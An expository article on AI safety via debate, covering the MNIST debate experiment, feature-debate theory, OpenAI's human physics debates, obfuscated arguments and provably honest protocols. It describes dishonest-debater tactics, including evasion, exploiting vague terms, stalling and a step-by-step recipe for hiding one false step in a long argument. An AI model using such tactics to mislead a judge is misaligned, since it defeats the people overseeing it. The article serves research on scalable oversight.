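In this experiment, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% with random pixels to 88.9%. Part of that gain comes from an easier task, because the judge only has to choose between the two digits the debaters named. If any wrong answer from the judge counts as a win for the dishonest debater, the judge chooses among all ten digits, as it did with random pixels, and the gain is 15 percentage points. Requiring each debater to commit to one digit adds about another 15 points.

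In OpenAI's summary of their work, Irving and colleagues suggest that honesty did well because an image probably contains more pixels that convincingly support the truth than pixels that support a lie. Even if that is true of handwritten digits, it may not be true of other questions.

### A debate in which nobody can lie about the facts

Kovařík and Carey define a general model, the debate game, to find out for which questions debate favours the truth. The game begins with a randomly chosen state of the world, which both debaters fully observe. They choose their answers simultaneously, then take turns arguing. The judge can make one check before dividing the reward, and the verdict is the answer of the debater with the higher reward. The error is the distance between the verdict and the truth. A debate is truth-promoting if the error is zero in every equilibrium and every possible world,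 and ε-truth-promoting if the error never exceeds ε.

Most of their results concern a simple version called feature debate, in which the world is a long list of facts and each argument reveals one of them. Each side makes one argument per round, so the judge hears 2N facts in a debate of N rounds. A debater would gain nothing by misstating a fact, because the opponent could point this out and the judge could check and punish it. The model therefore leaves such lies out, and every argument in the examples below is true. A debater can be dishonest only in the answer it gives and in which facts it reveals.

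The judge knows the prior probability of each state of the world and updates correctly on each fact, except that it treats the facts as if they had come up by chance, ignoring who picked them and why. The payoffs work as in the two-bit example from the same paper, so the debater closer to the judge's final belief wins.

A staircase light has two switches and is on when exactly one of them is up. Both are up, so the light is off. A judge must estimate how likely the light is to be on, and each debater may reveal one fact. The judge thinks each switch has a 10% chance of being up, so its initial belief that the light is on is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%. That belief rises to 90% if the judge sees that one switch is up, but falls to 0 if it sees that both are.

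Suppose the first speaker wants the judge's belief to be high and the second wants it low. If the first reveals one switch, the second will reveal the other, and the belief will drop to 0. The first speaker therefore does better to mention something irrelevant, the second does the same, and the judge stays at 18%. If their goals are swapped, the second speaker can make sure that the judge sees exactly one switch and ends at 90%, whatever the first does.

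Kovařík and Carey prove that if a coin toss decides who speaks first, the optimal answers are exactly those between these two figures, which in the example means from 18% to 90%. The right answer, 0%, is outside this interval. An answer outside the interval loses by its distance from it on average, so a debater that says 0% loses an average of 18 percentage points per game to one that says anything from 18% to 90%.

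With one more round, the truth wins. Either debater can then reveal both switches by itself, so the judge will end at 0% whatever the other debater does. The same argument works for any question whose answer depends on at most N facts. Either side can reveal all of them in an N-round debate, so the interval shrinks to the right answer. With just N + 1 relevant facts, however, the error can be as large as possible.

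### How true statements defeat a true answer

Kovařík and Carey describe several kinds of question on which short debates do badly. In one kind, the two sides have unequal burdens of proof. Suppose a machine is safe only if all three of its parts are sound, and they are. The judge thinks each part is equally likely to be sound or faulty, so it starts with a 1/8 belief that the machine is safe. Each debater can make two arguments. The honest debater answers "100%" and shows that two parts are sound, which raises the judge's belief to 1/2. Its opponent makes two irrelevant arguments. If the opponent answered "50%", it matches the judge's belief and wins by 50 percentage points. If it answered "0%", it gets a draw.

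If a part had been faulty, the debater arguing that the machine was unsafe could have settled the question by showing that part. The debate therefore gives the right answer in the seven worlds out of eight where a part is faulty, and fails only when the machine is safe. The failure is worse if sound parts are rare. If the judge expects each part to be sound only 1% of the time, then after seeing two sound parts it still gives the machine only a 1% chance of being safe.

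The judge could do better here by considering what a debater leaves out. A debater that had a faulty part to show would have shown it, so its silence suggests that the third part is sound. In models of disclosure, sellers reveal their quality because buyers make this kind of inference, but the judge in feature debate does not.

Debate fails in every world on exclusive-or questions, such as whether an odd number of switches are up. Suppose there are three switches, each equally likely to be up or down, and each debater has two arguments. Together the debaters could reveal all three switches, but neither can do so alone. As with the two hidden bits, the judge stays at 50% until it has seen everything, so a debater that answers "50%" can keep it there by using both turns on irrelevant facts. In equilibrium both debaters give that answer, and the error is one half in every world, compared with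 an average of 1/16 for the machine with fair odds.

Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater that admits ignorance and can justify it, so that questions too hard for a short debate don't produce confident wrong answers. A debater that answers "50%" appears to be admitting ignorance. It is correctly telling the judge that the debate cannot settle the question, but it is not ignorant itself.

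A debater can also waste its opponent's time. Suppose a drug works, and the judge's belief about it depends mainly on one trial result, which the judge considers equally likely to be good or bad. The trial could also have had any of five problems, such as a contaminated batch of samples, and each problem had a possible fix, such as replacing the batch. The judge gives each problem and each fix a 1% chance, so at first these possibilities barely affect its belief. In fact, all five problems occurred and the researchers fixed them all. When the honest debater's opponent truthfully reports the contaminated batch, the judge's belief that the drug works falls from about 50% to about 0.5%. The honest debater then has to use a turn to explain that the researchers replaced the batch, which only brings the belief back to where it was.

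If each side has five turns, the honest debater uses all of them on fixes and never reports the trial result. It can't skip any, because a single problem without its fix leaves the judge almost certain that the drug doesn't work. The debate ends with the judge at 50%. With a sixth turn, the honest debater could have reported the result and won. Kovařík and Carey note that stalling gets even easier if one problem takes several facts to explain away.

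A rule that judges debaters by how many true examples they can produce has a similar weakness. Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, imagine a politician who asks two economists for historical evidence on minimum-wage increases. Of 40 increases, 32 support one economist and 8 support the other. The politician has time to check four examples from each, and both can easily supply four genuine ones, so the politician can't tell from the examples which economist has more.

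The politician can find out which economist has more examples by announcing an arbitrary preference in advance, such as for countries whose names have seven letters, because that economist is more likely to have some that fit. One rule that Heckett and Conitzer analyse ranks all possible submissions at random and favours whoever submits the higher-ranked one. The economist with 32 examples can choose from 35,960 sets of four, and the other from 70, so the one with fewer examples would win about two in a thousand debates. This rule measures how many examples each side has, not how good they are, so it would not help with the switches.

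### What the last word is worth

The second speaker has an advantage in feature debate because no one can reply to its final argument. Kovařík and Carey prove that when two debaters give different answers from the optimal interval, the second speaker wins by exactly the difference between the answers. In the first staircase example, if one debater answers 30% and the other 80%, the second speaker always wins by 50 percentage points. The interval is as wide as the largest such advantage, and the worst-case error is at least half that width, because one end of the interval must be at least that far from the truth. A large advantage for the second speaker is therefore a sign that the debate isn't reaching the truth.

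The digit experiment fits this pattern. Moving second helped the honest debater by about 3 percentage points when the liar had to name its digit first, and by 14 to 17 points in the versions where it did not. The judge was also less accurate in those versions. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, found a significant advantage for the second speaker when language models took turns debating 145 subjective questions. Those questions have no agreed answers, so the experiment could not show whether the verdicts were also less accurate.

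Irving and colleagues suggest a related test: asking for the judge's opinion after each statement. If that opinion still swings back and forth near the end, the debate is not working. They also suggest removing the advantage by having both debaters speak at once, holding each debate twice with the order reversed, or giving one side extra points, as Go does. These changes make the contest fairer to the debaters but don't necessarily make the verdict more accurate. In the staircase example, the truth lost even though a coin toss decided who spoke first.

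A debate can end far from the truth even when speaking last gives no advantage. With three evenly balanced switches, the judge's belief stays at 50% throughout, so the last speaker gains nothing, but the verdict is always 50 percentage points from the truth.

### Independent evidence

Order also makes no difference when each fact is independent evidence about the question. Each fact then multiplies the judge's odds by a fixed amount, whatever else the judge has heard. Both debaters present their strongest facts, and Kovařík and Carey prove that the only equilibrium answer is the belief those facts produce.

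Suppose the question is whether a company committed fraud, and the judge starts at even odds. Ten facts point to fraud, and each doubles the odds. Two facts point the other way, and each divides the odds by eight. Given all twelve facts, the odds of fraud are 2¹⁰ / 8² = 16 to 1, or 94%. If each side can present only two facts, the odds are 2² / 8² = 1 to 16, or 6%. In the only equilibrium, both debaters answer 6%. If each side could present seven facts, the odds would be 2⁷ / 8² = 2 to 1 in favour of fraud, because the side arguing against it has only two facts to present.

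The error equals the difference between the evidence each side left unsaid. One side had eight facts left that each doubled the odds, and the other had none. Short debates like this therefore favour the side with a few strong facts over the side with many weaker ones.

A judge can sometimes estimate how much it has not heard. If the debaters present their strongest facts first, no fact they left out can be stronger than the last one they presented. A judge that had heard four facts and knew there were twelve could work out that the other eight might multiply the odds of fraud by as much as 2⁸ = 256, so it would know that the 6% estimate was far from certain.

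Kovařík and Carey also study questions that depend on an infinite list of facts, where each fact matters at most half as much as the one before it and each argument reveals one binary digit of a fact. They prove that 55 rounds are enough to limit the verdict's error to 0.6% of the range of possible answers.

### Claims that an opponent can challenge

Exclusive-or questions belong to PSPACE, so debate can solve them in Irving and colleagues' model. Feature debate can solve them only if one debater has time to reveal every fact, because its debaters can reveal facts but cannot make a claim about many facts at once.

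Suppose there are about a million switches (2²⁰), and debater A says that an odd number of them are up. As in the prime-counting game, B can make A say whether the number of up switches in each half is odd or even, then dispute A's answer for one half. After 20 steps they disagree about a single switch, and the judge looks at it. In feature debate, one debater would need about a million turns to settle the same question.

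Irving and colleagues describe a similar, informal game between people. Two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about which it is before a judge who can't see it. They may say anything, but each can reveal only one pixel. The honest player says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. The liar has to explain the green, so he says it is a blade of grass. The honest player replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Each lie commits the liar to another claim, until the players disagree about a pixel that one of them can reveal. Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie in this game, but they did not run a formal experiment.

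In the fraud case, a debater could claim to have ten facts that each double the odds, and its opponent could challenge any one of them. Irving and colleagues suggest such summaries for combining several lines of evidence. They expect the summaries to work when the evidence combines through a simple operation such as addition, but are unsure whether they would work more generally. Kovařík and Carey consider claims like these critical to the success of debate, but their model does not include them. Such claims help the honest side only if a debater facing a false one can tell which part to challenge.

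## How can a debater win with an argument nobody can refute?

In 2019 and 2020, researchers at OpenAI had people play debate to test whether an honest debater can in practice show a judge the flaw in a false argument. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes the first experiments. Two people who understood physics well stood in for powerful AI systems, and a judge who knew much less had to choose between their answers. One debater honestly defended the right answer, while the other defended a wrong one and could mislead the judge in any way the rules allowed.

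The questions came from a book of short, tricky physics problems that need little mathematics. In one, a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts, and the solver has to work out whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same. The team wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. A small but statistically significant improvement would not have been enough, because in the theory honesty has a systematic advantage.

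At first the debaters just exchanged short messages. These debates did not work reliably, even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them and could question the debaters.

### Dishonest tactics and the rules against them

The simplest tactic was evasion. In one debate, the honest side asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest side pretended not to understand, to gain time, and asked its own question to change the subject. Dishonest debaters also tried to frame the problem first. If the judge accepted a misleading framing, every claim within it could be true and still point to the wrong answer.

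Barnes and colleagues replaced free conversation with rounds. In each round, the debaters simultaneously submit arguments of two to four claims each, then object to parts of each other's argument. The next round covers only one disputed objection, and this narrowing continues until the judge has a narrow point to decide. Whoever wins that point wins the debate. Later rules also let a debater dispute whether a set of true claims supports the answer.

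Arguments were limited to 250 characters, so debaters had to use terms loosely, and the dishonest side exploited this. One debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the total amount of displaced water doesn't necessarily. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase in displacement would make the water spill over, but there is no increase. The debater could use whichever meaning suited the claim under attack. The judge couldn't simply penalize vagueness, because honest debaters were also vague.

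The team responded by adding cross-examination, an idea that came out of a conversation with Chelsea Voss. The system saves a copy of a debater each time it makes a statement. The opponent can later question the copy about what the statement meant and show the judge its reply. The copy has no record of what happened after the statement, so it can't adapt its answer to the later debate.

Suppose a debater claims that there are 5 primes up to 10, when there are 4 (2, 3, 5 and 7). It says that there are 3 primes up to 5 and 2 "between 5 and 10". The second count is right only if "between" includes 5, but then the debater has counted 5 twice. When the opponent asks the saved copy of the debater what "between" means, the copy has to answer without knowing whether the opponent will attack the count or the addition. If it always gives the same meaning, the opponent attacks whichever part that meaning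 makes false. If its answers vary, the opponent asks several times and shows the judge the contradiction.

People can't be copied, so the human debaters used substitutes for copies. If an answer surprised the opponent, the debate could return to the point where the term first appeared, with its meaning now fixed. Alternatively, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate could answer in the debater's place.

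For debaters with unlimited computing power, cross-examination extends what debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, the problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. It may also make training unstable, because a dishonest debater benefits when its copies agree with each other but its opponent, which is another copy, can't predict their answers. Barnes and colleagues suspected that this game has no equilibrium.

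The debaters also needed a way to decide which claim to pursue. A judge who hears two physicists accuse each other of mistakes cannot tell which accusation to follow up, but the physicists may know. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) therefore let debaters give up a small part of their score to choose the claim. An honest debater who has seen a real mistake regains those points by exposing it, while a dishonest one keeps losing points and finds nothing. Without this penalty, a dishonest debater could keep the debate from ending by returning to the same irrelevant question.

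Another rule dealt with overconfidence. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. An honest debater says 98%, and a dishonest one says 99.99%. If the debater whose figure was closer to the outcome won, the dishonest one would win 98% of the time, and training would teach overconfidence. Barnes and Christiano instead scored debaters by the logarithm of the probability they gave the actual outcome. The dishonest debater then scores about 0.02 higher than the honest one when the claim is true but about 5.3 lower when it is false, so honesty does better on average.

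### One wrong step in a hundred

None of these rules helps if the honest debater doesn't know where the mistake is. Barnes ran into this problem while playing both sides of a debate about water squirting from two pipes. Without friction, the water had to squirt equally far from both, because otherwise somebody could build a perpetual motion machine. But an argument from Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, seemed to show that one pipe would squirt farther. As the honest debater, Barnes was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not find the error.

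Suppose a debater supports a false claim with an argument of 100 plausible steps. Every step must be right for the argument to work, and exactly one is wrong. Both debaters know that the claim is false, but neither knows which step is wrong. If the honest debater challenges a step at random, it has a 1 in 100 chance of finding the error. Repeatedly halving the argument doesn't help. In the prime-counting game, debater B knew which half contained the mistake, but here the honest debater has to guess, and it must guess right about seven times in a row. It can truthfully say only that any particular step has a 1% chance of being wrong.

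Now suppose another debater supports a true claim with 100 correct steps. Its dishonest opponent says that one step must be wrong but that it cannot tell which. The judge sees almost the same debate as before. One side defends a long argument, the other says it contains an error somewhere, and the step the judge checks is correct.

The judge learns very little from checking a few more steps. If the two cases are equally likely at first, finding one correct step raises the probability that the argument is sound from 50% to 50.3%, and finding ten raises it to 52.6%. To be 95% sure, the judge must check 95 of the 100 steps. The debate would then save no work because, as Barnes and Christiano point out, anyone with the resources to check that much could have both sides write out their whole arguments and have a trained model look for errors.

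The table shows how often the truth wins under three simple rules for a judge who can check one random step.

| Judge's rule | Sound argument for a true claim | Obfuscated argument for a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accept unless the checked step is wrong | 100% | 1% |
| Reject every long argument | 0% | 100% |
| Toss a coin unless the checked step is wrong | 50% | 50.5% |

If the two kinds of argument are equally common, the correct side wins between 50% and 50.5% of the time under all three rules. Accepting unrefuted arguments rewards obfuscation, while rejecting them lets a dishonest debater defeat a sound argument just by claiming it contains an error.

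In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Barnes describes the problem as one of completeness, the property that a debater can successfully defend true claims. A judge can always protect soundness, the property that nobody can successfully defend a false claim, by ignoring any argument that might be obfuscated. But then true claims that need long arguments also lose.

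### What the opponent cannot compute

A player who bluffs in Kuhn's poker game relies on the opponent not seeing their card. In debate, the whole of a flawed argument may be visible, and the two debaters may be copies of the same model, but the location of the error stays hidden because finding it would take too much computation. As in poker, the bluff works because honest players make the same move with good hands. If nobody ever gave a long, sound argument, the judge could safely reject all long ones.

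The judge's best strategy also depends on how often debaters use obfuscated arguments. In the 100-step example, a judge who wants to be right as often as possible should accept an argument after one successful check if no more than about half of such arguments are obfuscated. Dishonest debaters can therefore use obfuscation quite often before the judge has reason to stop trusting long arguments.

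A poker player knows their own hand, but the dishonest debater knows only that its claim is false, not where its argument fails. Calling a bluff is also much less effective in debate, because a challenge reveals one step of a hundred, while a call in poker reveals the card. In Kuhn's game, a bet of twice the ante is enough to stop bluffing. If obfuscation wins 99 times in 100, the penalty for being caught would have to be more than 99 times the prize for obfuscation to do worse than a draw.

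### How to build an obfuscated argument

To defend a false claim F, a debater can choose a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and assert both "A" and "if A, then F". Together, the two imply F. In formal logic, "if A, then F" is false only when A is true and F is false, so exactly one of the debater's two statements is false. Nobody can tell which one without knowing whether A is true. Barnes and Christiano show how to split each of these statements again, using new statements B and C, which gives four statements, still with only one false. Seven rounds of splitting in total produce 128 statements, only one of them false.

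The debater looks for a sub-claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The sub-claim must also sound like something an honest debater would say and be substantial enough to support the answer. The debater asserts the sub-claim, argues that the answer follows from it, and repeats the process. Eventually the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

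As a more concrete example, a computer can quickly show that a very large number is not prime, even though its factors may be practically impossible to find. A dishonest debater can claim that such a number is prime because it has no prime factor below some value X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but an opponent who could reliably identify a false one could also factor the number. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) extends the example by dividing the possible factors into many intervals. The dishonest debater claims that each interval contains none, and if the number is the product of two primes, at most two of these claims are false.

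Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to fool a judge, because the honest debater could point out that a proof about a primality test is much easier to check than a search for factors. They were more worried about physics, where they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the questions they were studying and could not tell, at the early branches, which half contained the mistake.

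Their honest arguments didn't look much better. They wrote out two for comparison, and each had about 30 claims with less than half of the argument filled in. To side with the honest debater on the final claims, a judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which they thought was probably unreasonable.

An expert may be justifiably 90% sure of an answer without being able to give a lay judge an argument that supports that much confidence. The expert's reasoning uses concepts and intuitions that the judge lacks, and replacing them with simple steps can make the argument very long. Even an honest debater may then be unable to keep track of the argument it has to give.

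### Are such arguments common?

The evidence from 2020 is suggestive but weak. Barnes told Filan (2021) that the team had not robustly shown by experiment that people can win this way, and had not systematically shown the arguments to other experts to see if they could find the errors. The team had written several such arguments and concluded from reading them that someone could become good at it with practice.

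One reader suggested that the honest debater could start a second debate about whether its opponent's argument was obfuscated. One reply was that the reasons for suspicion may be hard to explain. For example, a physicist may feel that an argument about forces is unnecessarily messy when one about energy would be simple, but a judge without a physicist's experience cannot check that feeling.

Another proposal was to have both debaters write out their full arguments in advance, so that each could quote the other's contradictions and unsupported statements. This works when the arguments are short enough to write out, but debate was meant to settle questions whose full arguments are far too long for that. If the debaters have only polynomial computing time, the theoretical guarantee drops from PSPACE to a class called MA, in which one side supplies a complete proof of manageable length and the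 judge checks it using random choices.

Obfuscated arguments may also be harder to build than the recipe suggests, because the error has to be spread so thinly that no part looks much more doubtful than the rest. A commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of a model that learned to translate from text in only one language. The model may have no explicit argument for a translation, but a false account of the language might soon contradict itself. Another commenter replied that weaker versions are probably common, for example when a debater presents the best plan it has found but suspects it could find a better one with more work. In most such cases, giving the opponent more computing time would expose the problem. Factoring is harder because a search for factors may reveal nothing useful until it succeeds.

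By 2025, Barnes thought it "definitely plausible" that the recipe would not work for arbitrary claims. The honest debaters in the physics experiments might also have used the wrong tactics. They could have relied more on independent lines of evidence, so that one mistaken step would not invalidate their whole argument. In the same exchange under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Irving said that later experiments had been too small or otherwise too weak to detect the problem. Their failure to find it is therefore only weak evidence that the problem is absent.

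A commenter on Barnes and Christiano's post suggested that this strategy might come naturally to machine-learning models but not to humans. Training also rewards whatever wins, so a model could learn the strategy without being taught it.

Using copies of one model as debaters prevents either side from hiding an error that only it knows about. Irving argues that a debater should not be able to hide what it knows from a similar opponent that can see its thoughts or context, though a stronger or very different debater still could. But in an obfuscated argument neither debater knows where the error is, so reading the opponent's thoughts does not reveal it.

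The honest debater could instead test whether its opponent knows as much as it claims. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes how this would work for factoring. The honest debater multiplies two primes of its own and asks a fresh copy of its opponent about the possible factors of the product. If the copy wrongly claims that an interval contains no factor, the honest debater reveals the one it contains. This requires test problems that look exactly like the real ones but have answers the honest debater already knows. Such tests are too hard to produce for some problems in cryptography. The copy could also say that it doesn't know, and nobody has a general way to show that the test problem and the original are equally difficult.

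### Can someone point out every flaw?

Debate relies on the idea that if an argument is bad, somebody can explain why. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* states this as the assumption that there are no "indescribably bad arguments". Under this assumption, every bad argument has a defeater, the post's term for an explanation that shows the judge what is wrong with it. A defeater is also an argument, so a bad defeater must have its own defeater.

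The post adapts this assumption from Stuart Armstrong's conjecture that for any sufficiently terrible outcome, there is some way to explain to people why it would be terrible. If an outcome violates our values, we should be able to recognise the violation once somebody explains it. Similarly, it is unclear what it would mean for an argument to be bad if no explanation could show that it was. The post presents the assumption as a reasonable conjecture.

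Obfuscated arguments are compatible with the assumption. In the 100-step example, "step 63 is wrong" is a short and good defeater, but finding it may take more computation than either debater has. Debate therefore needs either the stronger assumption that an honest debater can find the flaw with the resources it has, or a protocol that doesn't require it to. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that one such protocol can resist obfuscation under certain conditions.

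Good arguments may also have convincing but false rebuttals, which the post calls pseudo-defeaters. If a dishonest debater can always produce another pseudo-defeater, the winner may be whoever speaks last. The post proposes scoring that is not zero-sum, so that a beaten debater has a reason to concede. Even then, honesty may be only one of several equilibria.

A model may rely on a rule of thumb that worked on millions of training examples, without having an argument for it or being able to recall the individual examples. In principle, debaters could test the rule by repeatedly halving the training data, as in the prime-counting game. But Barnes told Filan that debaters can't reasonably be expected to remember how well the rule did on each part of the data. If the rule is wrong, the honest debater may not know which half to dispute.

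## Which debate protocols are proved to favour the honest side?

Since 2023, researchers have published three debate protocols with proofs that honesty wins even when the honest debater has limited computing power. In each, one model, Alice, gives an answer and defends it, and another, Bob, challenges it. Each protocol handles obfuscated arguments, whose errors neither debater can find, in a different way and with different drawbacks.

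All three treat human judgment as a black box (an "oracle" in complexity theory) that returns a person's verdict on any question without showing how the person reached it. The use of a black box is the main reason for having a second debater. A single untrusted prover can convince a weak verifier of the answer to any problem in PSPACE, but only if the whole computation has a precise mathematical description. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* explains that this theorem is false once the computation includes calls to a black box. Competing debaters avoid this problem because one of them can point to the call that the other got wrong.

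### Writing out the whole argument

"Doubly efficient" means the honest debater needs little more computing time than it takes to solve the problem, and the judge needs far less. The motivating example is a model that drafts contracts. A misplaced comma can cost a company millions, so every passage matters, but lawyers can't read every draft the model produces in training.

Suppose checking a contract takes T steps, some mechanical and some requiring human judgment. Alice carries out all the steps and writes down each result. Bob points to a step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that one. If Alice worked honestly and reached the right answer, Bob has no mistake to find. If her answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, and Bob can find it by redoing the steps one at a time. The debaters need time proportional to T log T, and the judge needs only a fixed number of human verdicts,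 however long the contract is.

In this protocol, the honest strategy wins whatever the other side does. Unlimited computing power doesn't help a dishonest debater, because every step is visible and quick to check.

Human verdicts vary, so a second version of the protocol has Alice state, at each step, how likely a person would be to say yes. The debaters then settle the step's result with a random number that neither controls, which they get by each contributing a number between 0 and 1 and keeping the fractional part of the sum. Bob can stop the debate at any step and have the judge poll people about it. In the paper's example, Alice reviews the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. She leaves out one study and says there is a 75% chance that a person would see a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, human raters examine the study, and Alice wins if the share who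 see the flaw is close enough to 75%.

Tiny errors can add up over a long computation. If each of 1,000 steps is off by a tenth of a percentage point, the final probability could be off by as much as 100 points. The theorem therefore includes a constant K such that if every verdict's probability shifts by at most δ, the final probability shifts by at most Kδ. The number of human verdicts then grows with K² and does not depend on T. Even with K = 1, the protocol's constants still require about 20 million verdicts on the disputed step. The honest side wins at least 60% of these debates, and repeating them raises that figure.

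The more basic drawback is that Alice must write out an argument that a person could check in full, given enough time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a large software change, where Alice would have to document how and why every part works, thoroughly enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance. Recursive debate avoids this work by exploring only a small part of the argument, but that also makes obfuscation possible. The conference slides for *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* list obfuscated arguments as a problem for future work.

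### Giving odds instead of finding the mistake

Brown-Cohen and colleagues returned to recursive debate in 2025 and changed Bob's role. In their prover-estimator protocol, Bob only estimates how likely Alice's sub-claims are to be true, without having to find her mistake. Alice has to show where his estimates are wrong and whether they are too high or too low.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives the probability that the right answer is "yes".
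2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into q sub-claims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of answers to the sub-claims. A trusted program draws one combination at random from these probabilities and works out whether it makes the claim true.
4. The program compares the result with Bob's earlier probability for the claim. If Bob had said 30% and the draw makes the claim true, the gap is 0.7. Alice gains in proportion to the gap if she had said "too low" and loses as much if she had said "too high".
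5. Alice picks one sub-claim, and the debate continues with Bob's probability for it. After d rounds of splitting, the judge decides the last sub-claim, and that verdict takes the place of the random draw.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The stakes rise by a constant factor ρ each round. Alice also gets a small reward at the start if her answer matches a random draw from Bob's first probability.

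In the obfuscated argument, one step in 100 is wrong. Bob says the claim is certainly false, exactly one step is wrong, and each step is 99% likely to be right. These figures are consistent, so Alice gains nothing from the first comparison. She then picks a step for the judge to check. If she says 99% is too low, she gains 0.01 with probability 0.99 and loses 0.99 with probability 0.01, so her expected gain is zero. It is also zero if she says "too high". In classic debate, the same argument would survive 99 times in 100.

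Alice can profit only if she knows something about the steps that isn't reflected in Bob's odds. The theorem guarantees that Bob, without using much more computing power than Alice, can always find odds that she cannot tell from the truth, on average. In the proof, Bob starts with arbitrary odds. Whenever a test built from Alice's behaviour distinguishes them from the right answers, he adjusts them to pass it. A standard result about this kind of correction limits how many adjustments he can need.

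Nobody can run this procedure, because each adjustment requires the right answers. The proof shows only that a good Bob of limited size exists. Training still has to find one, and it did not when Guan and Hou (2026) trained small models on this protocol in *When Debate Fails*.

Alice has to commit first, as the leader in a Stackelberg equilibrium, because the proof builds Bob by correcting his odds against one particular Alice, and a different Alice might be able to exploit them. The tests also average over many questions, so Bob's odds can be badly wrong on a single question as long as Alice can't tell which one. Honest answers earn more over many debates, but the outcome of one debate is weak evidence of whether her answer was right.

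An honest Alice doesn't earn much more than one who is sometimes wrong. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, an honest Alice can count on an average reward of at least 1/256. An Alice who answers a share s of questions correctly can count on no more than s/256, plus a small error that Bob can reduce by computing more. Being wrong on one question in ten therefore lowers the reward she can count on by about 0.0004 per debate, while the last round alone can change her reward by almost one point. If the assumptions hold for nearly all questions, Alice answers nearly all of them correctly in every approximate equilibrium.

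The bound on Bob's size also contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of sub-claims, because he needs odds for every combination of answers. This factor is 512 for three sub-claims and more than 10⁸⁹ for 99, so the guarantee is useful only when Alice splits each claim into a few parts.

### Why the argument has to be stable

Bob can use the same odds against an honest Alice. Suppose she supports a true claim with 100 correct steps, and Bob says that the claim is certainly false and that each step is 99% likely to be right. He is completely wrong about the claim but off by only 0.01 on each step. If Alice splits one of those steps into another 100, he needs to be off by only 0.0001 on each new step. The judge rules only after this splitting, when Bob's error is too small to penalise much.

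Stability limits how fast Bob can shrink his error. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. This must hold for every ε and every way the errors might be linked. At ρ = 4, if Bob gives a true claim 0% and wants to stay consistent, he must be off by at least 1/4 on some sub-claim, then by at least 1/16, then by at least 1/64. The rising stakes make up for this shrinking error. His first lie deprives Alice of 1/256, but he later loses at least 1/64 for it, whichever round the correction comes in.

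The protocol needs stability for completeness but not for soundness. If every argument for a true answer is unstable, an honest Alice may be unable to defend it, but a dishonest Alice still gains nothing on average from obfuscation.

The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, and the protocol described here is the corrected one from July 2026. The correction also introduced a new definition of stability. In their 2025 post, Brown-Cohen and Irving wanted Bob to be more confident in the main claim than in each sub-claim. If he believed each sub-claim with 90% probability, for example, he should believe the main claim with 95%. A majority vote does this when the doubts are independent. If each of three sub-claims has an independent 10% chance of being false, at least two are false only 2.8% of the time.

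But Bob can make the doubts correlated. If false sub-claims always come in pairs, two of the three can be false 15% of the time while each one is false only 10% of the time. The corrected definition allows for every such pattern. As a result, ρ is never below 1 for an argument whose conclusion depends on its sub-claims, and the theorem has to allow for errors that may grow from the sub-claims to the conclusion. The factor by which the stakes rise could be set to any value above 2 in the 2025 protocol, but now equals ρ.

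One way to make an argument stable is to replace each piece of evidence with a vote among several. John von Neumann used this method in the 1950s to design reliable machines from unreliable parts. It works only if the pieces of evidence are independent. If five studies all rely on one faulty data set, a vote among them doesn't make the argument more stable, and the protocol cannot detect the problem, so soundness depends on the designer being right about independence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues still state their theorem about such votes using the older definition, in which doubts shrink.

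### Measuring how delicate an argument is

In October 2026, Li and colleagues turned stability into a rule that Bob can enforce. They measure stability with fractional block sensitivity, a quantity from the theory of how many inputs an algorithm has to read. An argument is ρ-stable exactly when its fractional block sensitivity is at most ρ.

Let f be the rule that turns the answers to q sub-claims into a verdict on the claim, and let z be the answers that Alice gives. A set S of sub-claims is a sensitive block if changing every answer in S, and no others, changes the verdict. Fractional block sensitivity is the solution to a linear program that gives each sensitive block a weight w:

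maximise Σ w(S) over all sensitive blocks S, with every w(S) ≥ 0 and, for each sub-claim i, the weights of the blocks containing i adding up to at most 1.

The weights describe how a liar could spread mistakes around, changing the verdict as often as possible without being wrong too often about any one sub-claim. Every linear program has a partner, its dual, with the same solution. Here the dual gives each sub-claim a weight t:

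minimise Σ t(i) over all sub-claims i, with every t(i) ≥ 0 and, for each sensitive block S, the weights of the sub-claims in S adding up to at least 1.

These weights describe how an inspector could divide limited attention without missing any set of mistakes large enough to change the verdict.

Suppose a claim counts as true if more than half of 600 papers support it, and Alice says that 400 do. If the claim is false, at most 300 papers support it, so Alice is wrong about at least 100 of her 400. Giving each of the 400 a weight of 1/100 therefore satisfies the dual, with a total weight of 4. No smaller total works, so ρ = 4. Bob can ignore the 200 papers that Alice says don't support the claim. If he picks one of the other 400 at random, he has at least a 1 in 4 chance of finding a lie.

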